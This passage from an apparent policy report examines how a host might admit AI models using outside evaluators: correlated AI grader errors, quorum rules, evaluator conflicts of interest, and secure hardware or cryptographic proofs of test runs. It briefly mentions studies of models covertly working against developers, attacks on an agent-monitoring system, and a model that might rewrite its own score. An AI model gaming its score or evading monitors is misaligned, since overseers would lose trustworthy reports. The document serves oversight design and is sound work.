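The most obvious shared cause of error is the developer, D. If D connects all three evaluators to a more cautious model than the one it supplies to H, they could all do excellent work and still reach the same wrong conclusion. Evaluators may also use the same public tasks, or the same AI model to grade the answers.

AI graders can share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's measure, the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

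Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Both studies concern AI models that label or compare text, so they don't show how often teams of human testers make the same mistake. But they give H a good reason to ask which AI models its evaluators use for grading.

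*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to divide a reviewer's errors into those with a shared cause and those that happen independently. Adding reviewers reduces the risk from independent errors but not from shared ones. In the example above, H could require passes from ten evaluators whose errors share a cause and still admit an unsafe model 5% of the time. Two evaluators with no shared cause of error would both wrongly pass it only 1% of the time.

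The assumption that half of an evaluator's errors have a shared cause is close to the upper limit of 46% that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate for AI judges from Kohli's results. It may look pessimistic next to the 0.5% to 5% or so that safety engineers expect for electronic systems designed to differ from one another. The 46% depends on Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, and they warn that it may not carry over from judging text to auditing.

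Evaluators that share no tools can still overlook the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI evaluators would probably all struggle to find a well-hidden backdoor, whatever tools they used.

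H can use the proficiency test to estimate roughly how much its own evaluators' errors overlap. In cyber risk, A missed two of the ten planted flaws, B missed one and C missed two. If A and C also missed the flaw that B missed, H should be concerned, because this would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Ten flaws are too few to measure the overlap precisely. H can also adopt Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown is not independent" and count two evaluators that won't disclose their grading models as one.

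### One failure among several passes

A simple two-of-three rule would let H admit a model that A and C passed and B failed, but it would ignore the information in B's result. Suppose that one in ten models submitted to H is unsafe, and that each evaluator independently passes 10% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones. If all three pass a model, the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 6,600. If two pass it and one fails it, the chance is about 1 in 80.

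A failure can also be stronger evidence than a pass. If B has a recording of M breaking into a test network, the recording is no less convincing because A and C never elicited the same behaviour.

H should therefore hold the model and ask the evaluators to compare their work. A or C can repeat the tasks that M completed for B. If M again completes enough of them to exceed H's threshold, H refuses it. If B's scoring program counted failed attacks as successes, B signs a correction. If the evaluators tested different configurations, H counts only the results for the one it will run. D should not be able to settle the disagreement by hiring a fourth evaluator to outvote B.

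In He and Yu's scheme, certain evaluators can veto certain kinds of request. If H gave all three evaluators a permanent veto, a model would in effect have to pass all three, and H would refuse 27.1% of safe models. A temporary hold would delay the same 27.1%, but H could release most of them after the review.

### Emergency exceptions

Suppose M is in service when D finds a flaw that lets attackers read other customers' conversations. D sends a corrected version within hours. Its digest is new, so no evaluator's result applies to it. H could keep serving the flawed version, switch M off, or serve the corrected version untested. Switching M off is usually the right choice, but it could do serious harm if a hospital relied on M.

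He and Yu's system has an emergency procedure that can change how many approvals a request needs. The procedure still requires a full record, permission limited to the exact change, and a review afterwards. In their test, permission typically lasted 120 seconds in an emergency, compared with 300 seconds for ordinary destructive actions. The test used 2,000 synthetic emergencies, so it doesn't show how people would use the procedure under pressure.

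While an evaluator runs a short test, H could let two named managers jointly approve one exact version for seven days, only for the customers who need it. The managers could waive a missing or outdated result but not an invalid signature or an unresolved failure. A launch date or pressure from a customer shouldn't count as an emergency. H should publish the number of exceptions each year, because the gate has little effect if a third of models get one.

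### Who may change the rules

Whoever wants M approved should not be able to change the threshold. SLSA suggests that two parties might need to agree to any change in a verifier's expectations, so that an attacker can't make one alone. H could require both the head of security and a director with no sales targets to sign every new version of the policy.

When H loosens a rule, the new version should apply only to models that developers submit after H has published it. Otherwise, H could loosen a rule just to let a particular model pass. H may need to tighten a rule immediately, for instance after learning of a new kind of attack, and should then recheck the models it already serves.

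A public log can show which rules applied when a decision was made. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a system in which the funding agency signs its approved configuration when it adopts its policy and records it in such a log. Nobody can then quietly rewrite the rules to fit a decision. H could log each version of its policy and include the current version's digest in every decision record.

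### Model M at H's gate

D restored B's access in June, and B finished its delayed cyber test on 16 July. M completed 17 of B's 300 tasks, or 5.7%, with an interval whose upper end is 8.9%. M completed 15 of the 17 in the first nine days because B had started with the easiest tasks. H had set the threshold for B's tasks at 10%, so M passed. H now has a result for every commission in the log and runs the check on 2 August 2027.

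| Result | Last day of testing | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cyber | 30 April | 94 days old | Refuse |
| B, cyber | 16 July | Every step passes | Count |
| C, cyber | 7 May | 87 days old, every step passes | Count |
| B, biology | 9 July | Safeguards differ from the ones H will run | Refuse |
| C, biology | 18 June | Every step passes | Count |

The cyber results meet the quorum without A, because B and C both passed M and D does not pay C. Biology has only one valid pass. B's biology result has a valid signature and the right model digest, but B tested M with an extra filter that D uses on its own service and did not supply to H. If H installed the filter, C's biology result and both cyber results would be for the wrong configuration. H instead holds M and asks B to repeat the biology test without the filter.

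B's new test runs until 31 August. C's cyber result becomes too old on 6 August, which would leave only B's. A anticipates this and repeats its own cyber test from 2 to 27 August. Both new results are passes.

On 6 September, H runs the whole check again. A and B now satisfy the quorum for cyber risk, and B and C satisfy it for biology. The oldest of the four results, C's biology test, is 80 days old. H finds no revocations, saves the decision record, and compares the digests once more as the files load. M goes into service that afternoon, five weeks after the first check.

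## Guarding against evaluators with reasons to please developers

When host H put model M into service, two of the four results it relied on came from evaluator B, which earns a fifth of its income from M's developer, D. H's checks would have come out the same if B had tested M leniently to keep D as a customer. B's signature would still be valid, the digests would still match, and every sentence in B's report might be true.

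Even without a bribe, an evaluator that hopes to work with D again can give D the benefit of the doubt many times in a single test and sincerely believe each decision was fair.

### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

A fee for one job gives an evaluator little reason to flatter a developer, as long as the developer owes the fee whatever the result. The hope of being hired again gives it more reason. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer has a much stronger motive to please that developer than an evaluator with ten equal customers, which could survive losing any one of them.

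Evaluators that take no fee still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan hears from evaluators that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Developers can also choose not to offer access. In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* rejected the common belief that METR had standing arrangements to see models before release.

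An evaluator's ownership can change quickly. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute named the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator it had authorised to test models. In June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Scale also publishes rankings that compare Meta's models with those of its rivals. A gate operator that had recognised Scale in February would have had good reason to review that decision in June, even though the purchase doesn't show that Meta influenced the rankings.

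A developer can also reward an evaluator through other business. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Accenture has a similar mix of work at Anthropic. It evaluates models through Faculty and also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership that the two announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report from Faculty could put much more business at risk than Faculty's fee.

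Evaluators' individual staff have their own reasons to go easy on developers. Beth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, explains that METR, which she founded, has to compete for researchers with developers, whose pay is rising fast. A researcher who may later apply for a job at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Friendships have a similar effect, since it is hard to criticise a team's work after sharing an office with it for months.

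An evaluator's past job at a developer is harder to interpret, because people who leave a company over a disagreement may be tougher on it than outsiders would be. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI, but she told TIME in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of its most openly critical employees.

### How true statements can mislead

Suppose B tests D's next model, N, on 120 cyber tasks. H accepts a pass only if the top of the 95% interval for N's completion rate is below 10%. In a thorough test with ten attempts per task, N would complete 18 tasks, or 15%, and fail. B can still produce an apparent pass without writing anything false.

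| What B adjusts | What B does | What B can truthfully write |
|---|---|---|
| Test choice | Leaves out 40 tasks about stolen passwords, which include 16 of the 18 that N can complete | N completed 2 of 80 tasks (interval up to 8.7%) |
| Effort | Allows two attempts per task | N completed 5 of 120 tasks (interval up to 9.5%) |
| Threshold | Compares N with D's previous model, which completed 12 tasks | N showed no statistically significant increase |
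| Wording | Tests only single steps of an attack | We found no evidence that N can carry out a complete attack |
| Silence | Agrees with D to end the cyber test early | B publishes only its biology result |

The row on effort follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose N is capable of 28 of the tasks but has only a 10% chance of completing each one on any given attempt. With ten attempts at each task, it will complete about 18 of the 28 (65%). With two, it will complete about 5 (19%).

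Each of these decisions could also have an innocent explanation. Two attempts cost a fifth as much as ten, and B may honestly think the password tasks are unrealistic. H's software would detect the number of attempts, because B has to state it, but it would not detect that B dropped the password tasks after seeing N do well on them in a trial run.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. That freedom can help a diligent evaluator find problems the developer overlooked, but it also allows a timid evaluator to avoid finding them.

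### Shopping for a pass

A developer can get a misleading pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose D hires five evaluators to test an unsafe model, and each wrongly passes such a model 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five correctly fail it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. D therefore has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and if D is allowed to show only its best result, H will see the pass but not the fails.

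| Evaluators D hires | Chance of at least one pass | Chance of at least two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |

H's requirement of two passes makes shopping for evaluators much harder but doesn't stop it. If D hires five evaluators and shows H the best two results, an unsafe model is about eight times as likely to get through as when D hires only two.

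A pass is less informative when a developer hires several evaluators and publishes only a favourable result. Suppose one in ten models is unsafe, and each evaluator independently gives the wrong result for 10% of models, safe or unsafe. If the developer hired one evaluator and it passed the model, the chance that the model is unsafe is 1 in 82. If the developer hired five and picked a pass from their results, the chance is about 1 in 23.

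D gains less from shopping if evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each evaluator's errors have a shared cause, as in the earlier quorum example, hiring five gives D a 27.5% chance of a pass. Logging commissions in advance exposes any failures that D withholds. But D can also find out which evaluators are lenient before it hires anyone, and the log won't show that.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

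The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants over two years. For those plants:

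- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so hiring more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

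This is strong evidence about the combined changes, but the experiment can't show how well random assignment would have worked without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Leniency is harder to catch in AI evaluation because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again and get a similar number, whereas two skilled teams may each spend two weeks on a model and find different things. But an evaluator such as METR takes no fee and, unlike an obscure pollution auditor, depends on its public reputation. The experiment applies more to B, which D chooses and pays, than to METR.

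### Bond ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The main agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

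When only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P rated the same bonds lower. After S&P also began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P could expect larger fees or where the borrower's credit was weaker, which is where a conflict of interest should matter most. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else at S&P could have changed that year, but the comparison with Moody's rules out anything that affected both agencies equally.

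Rating agencies can also relax their own standards. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sell in slices of differing risk. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger slice than its main model supported. It made the biggest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest top slice, and bundles with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. An investor who saw the published rating but didn't know the model's result could not see the adjustment.

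More competition among evaluators doesn't necessarily help. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. California's efforts to increase the supply of AI auditors could have the same effect if developers keep choosing their own auditors.

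Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI audits may repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. The comparison is imperfect because bonds eventually pay out or default, which shows how accurate the rating was, while a dangerous model may go years without causing a disaster. But gates could reproduce one feature of the bond market. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so borrowers needed a good rating whether or not anyone believed it. Once enough hosts require a signed pass, developers will pay for one even if it contains little information.

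### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, and the company announced its partnership with Accenture six days later. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR, by contrast, covers its own costs at Anthropic.

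METR's employee-level access at Anthropic doesn't cover customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that the design could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally intends to share design details when they are important enough, after an internal review. It also encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

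Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reports that evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier, who receive less information than METR, have similar rights to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to make a good impression.

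Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator and have legal authority, so a bank can't remove them after a bad report. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and no law requires Anthropic to renew that agreement.

METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, a separate project, shows how much redactions can matter. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But redactions limited how far METR could explain its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were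 commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular cut.

The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. The finding is therefore a poor test of whether METR would publish something that truly hurt a developer. METR's *Updates* provides better evidence. In October 2026, it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

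Developers sometimes see METR's text before publication. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, and that METR approved the final text. Such a review is a good way to catch factual errors. To reassure readers that the edits did nothing more, METR could log a digest of its draft before sending it to Anthropic, and let a trusted reader compare the draft with the final text.

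### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
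| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the systems that monitor for it | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Tests from the later stages of training |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

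Apollo has published the clearest terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. The same applies to redactions. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove some of the evidence for them. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

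Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so a gate operator shouldn't treat its findings as independent. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a gate operator should ask the other three evaluators whether OpenAI pays them and on what terms.

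Critics object that the evaluators' access falls short of the employee-like access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

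OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Such requests help if Apollo already knows whom it wants to interview, but they don't help an employee with bad news who wants to approach Apollo privately.

The dispute sharpened after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so we can't tell from it whether they were related to outside scrutiny. The dismissals may still make the remaining staff more cautious about what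 they tell assessors.

### METR's money

METR works inside both companies, so its finances matter most. METR says its donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, including the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

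Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote that METR would accept donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

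METR's reply doesn't cover investors such as Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The donations to METR come from individuals, and such an indirect stake is weak evidence of influence. If H recognises METR, it should still record the stake in METR's admission file.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose any one donor. But it still depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models.

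METR could also publish what its free use of developers' models would have cost at list prices, to help readers judge how much that free use matters.

### Disclosure and publication rights

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, and it can reveal ties the gate operator doesn't know about. Epoch AI, a research institute, published a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch later said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

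None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, published a score of about 10%, and suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from using more computing power or a different set of problems. An evaluator that publishes a much lower score than its funder's is evidently not under the funder's control. Even so, readers in December needed to know who had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Support us* now mentions the partnership with OpenAI and funding from AI companies such as Google, although most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations.

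Disclosing how an evaluator is paid doesn't remove the pressure to please the developer, and readers may not know how far to discount the evaluator's results. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Guessers who saw the disclosure made some allowance for it, but too little.

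Guessing coins is very different from testing AI models, but the result suggests that a gate operator shouldn't rely on its own judgement to correct for an evaluator's conflict of interest. A fixed rule is safer, such as H's requirement that at least one result come from an evaluator that D doesn't pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) shows that evaluators can also set rules for themselves.

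An evaluator's right to publish guards against silence and soft wording. The risk falls mainly on the developer, because publication may reveal its trade secrets or details of a dangerous capability. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report it reviewed in 2025, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has seen both can at least tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. If the evaluator and developer disagree about a redaction, a government institute could read the passage and decide.

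### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Pooled funding removes the direct link between a favourable report and the evaluator's next fee. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the evaluators. Siegel-Singh and Anthropic both support pooling.

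The plan would begin with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, so the fund's managers might become as reluctant to upset developers as evaluators are now. A developer that disliked a report could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would require legislation. Neither kind of fund would give evaluators a right of access.

Having a third party assign evaluators, an option raised in the November report on California's AI safety laws, prevents developers from choosing lenient ones. It also gives B less reason to please D, because doing so no longer brings B more work from D. The main drawbacks are delay and poor matches. D would have to arrange security checks for a team it didn't choose, and a random draw could send a cyber specialist to test biology unless the draw were limited to evaluators recognised in biology.

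AI may have too few evaluators for random assignment to help much. If only two evaluators are competent in biology, D will work with each about half the time and get to know both well. Random assignment works best where there are many competent evaluators, as in Gujarat, so recognising more evaluators would also make it more effective.

### Repeat checks, rotation and liability

Repeat checks discourage low effort and careless scoring. Suppose B tests N on 300 tasks and wrongly marks 30 of N's successes as failures. A second evaluator that rescores 30 randomly chosen tasks has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these errors. Rescoring them from saved records costs far less than a new test. But those records don't show how N would have done with more attempts or on tasks B left out, so the second evaluator should also run a few tasks of its own choosing.

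Rotating evaluators is meant to keep them from becoming too familiar with a developer. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. These are correlations, and some factories may have improved between visits. Rotation seems weak by itself, because Gujarat already barred auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and the false readings still occurred.

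Changing evaluators is also expensive, because a new team may need weeks to learn how D trains its models. And there may be nobody else with the right skills. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating the whole organisation after a set period, but until the field grows, replacing only the lead evaluator every couple of years would preserve more knowledge.

Liability gives evaluators a reason to be thorough, but it can make them too cautious. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to more lawsuits. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. AI evaluators might likewise fail models that are safe to protect themselves, and a small nonprofit might be unable to afford insurance. It would be better to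 make evaluators liable for falsified results and gross carelessness, but not for every danger they miss.

Liability for developers is more promising. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to hire evaluators who find faults. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to developers with credible outside tests, though they acknowledge that AI risks are global and hard to insure. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and the case may show how much financial risk developers face.

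Only a law can fully deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. A law that specified how much time and access evaluators must receive would at least raise that minimum.

### Host H changes its terms

In October 2027, B tells H that D has offered B a three-year contract to test every new model. The contract would raise D's share of B's income from a fifth to about half. D's reasons are sensible, since B already knows D's systems and has passed D's security checks. But B would then find it very hard to fail one of D's models.

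H can't create a national fund, but it can change how developers buy the tests its gate requires. Starting with model N, D will pay an outside law firm a standard fee for each test. The firm will draw the evaluators by lot from H's recognised list and pay them regardless of what they find. H stays out of the draw because it earns money from popular models and might also prefer a lenient evaluator. A second evaluator will rescore a tenth of the tasks.

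D objects that it can't prepare secure access for an evaluator at short notice, so H agrees to hold each draw six weeks before testing begins. B turns down the three-year contract because much of its work would now go to whoever wins the draw. In cyber risk, D no longer knows which two of the three evaluators it will get. In biology, H still needs results from both B and C, so the draw will make no difference until A passes its second proficiency test.

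## Using secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to check that a test was run

Choosing evaluators at random gives them less reason to please developer D, but D could still connect them all to a more cautious model than the one it supplies to host H. H must also trust that each evaluator ran the test it describes and reported the score correctly. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs let H's software check some of this directly.

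### How a processor reports what it runs

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys the operating system never has, so even an administrator can't read or alter what runs inside. Phones use small ones to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent out large ones as "confidential computing".

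The most useful feature for a safety test is hardware attestation, the processor's signed report about itself. As the environment starts, the processor computes a digest, called the measurement, of the software it loads. That software runs the test and gives the processor digests of the model, the questions and the score. The processor signs the measurement and these digests with a key that its manufacturer has certified.

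*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three checks for the report's recipient. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, and the measurement must match an expected value. The report must also contain a random number the recipient has just sent, or somebody could present an old report as new.

A processor will sign the measurement of any software, including a program that prints "pass" whatever the model does. Somebody H trusts therefore has to review the source code, build the program from it and publish the resulting measurement as the expected value.

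### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer that won't show its model to the evaluator and an evaluator that won't show its questions to the developer. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A fresh secure environment starts and generates a pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key.
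3. The developer and the evaluator check this report. The developer then encrypts its model, and the evaluator encrypts its test, so that only this environment can read them.
4. The environment computes the digests of the model, code and questions. It runs the test in an inner compartment, which keeps the model and the test code from tampering with the measurements.
5. The processor signs a report linking those digests to a single overall score, and the environment publishes it in a public log.

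The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The secure environment had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, and too little memory for the full model. The researchers therefore stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

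| | Secure environment, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At the paper's own prices, the complete system costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. Evaluator A's cyber test of model M allowed up to 12 billion tokens (120 tasks, ten attempts each, 10 million tokens per attempt). Processing them all on one machine at the prototype's speed would take about 200 years and cost roughly $700,000.

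The smaller model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, partly because its input limit was shorter. The protocol includes an optional step in which the environment shrinks the model and signs a report linking the full version to the small one. Schnabl and colleagues regard a test of the small version as a valid approximation. That is risky when testing for dangerous capabilities, since the full model may succeed where the small one fails. H should insist on a test of the version it will serve.

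### Larger models on confidential GPUs

Newer GPUs can join the secure environment, which removes most of the delay. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran attested tests on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with an Intel processor. Llama-3.1-8B, without the 4-bit compression, completed the same general knowledge benchmark in 7.93 minutes with the measurements and 7.73 minutes without them. Both runs took place in a secure environment, so the difference doesn't include any time added by the environment itself.

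If the questions stay on disk during the test, the machine's owner could swap them after the software has measured them, and a simple measurement would miss the change. To guard against this, PAL\*M measures each question together with its position in the list when it reads that question. This added about a minute to the test.

Much larger models run in secure environments with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) served a model with 229 billion parameters and lost about 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%. They work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, and did not measure the system's security or how long hardware attestation takes. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100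 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model in confidential mode reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. An evaluator that runs many attempts at once should therefore reserve extra capacity.

These results suggest that an attested run of fixed questions on a large model is practical today. A test like A's is harder because the model acts as an agent, sending commands to other machines and reading their replies. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that research on confidential GPUs has mostly concerned secrecy, not whether an agent's messages to its tools are authentic. Unless A's test network also had secure environments, H would have to trust A's account of what happened there. A would also have to keep the scoring program out of the model's reach, since a model that exploits loopholes might rewrite its own score and get a valid signature on it.

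### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer first publishes a digest of the model's weights, and can then prove that the weights with that digest produced a particular answer to a particular question. The verifier never sees the weights, and nobody has to trust a chip maker.

A verifier can check a calculation without repeating all of it. Suppose someone claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 5x + 7 for every x. The verifier tries x = 10, gets 156 on one side and 157 on the other, and rejects the claim. Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of x, so a verifier who picks x at random from a million values has at most a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of missing a false claim. Proofs for AI models turn the whole calculation into claims of this sort and add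 cryptographic methods to hide the weights.

The developer should commit to the weights before it sees the test questions, or it could train the model on them. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a sale in which the seller publishes a digest of the weights, the buyer then sends the test, and the seller returns the answers with proofs.

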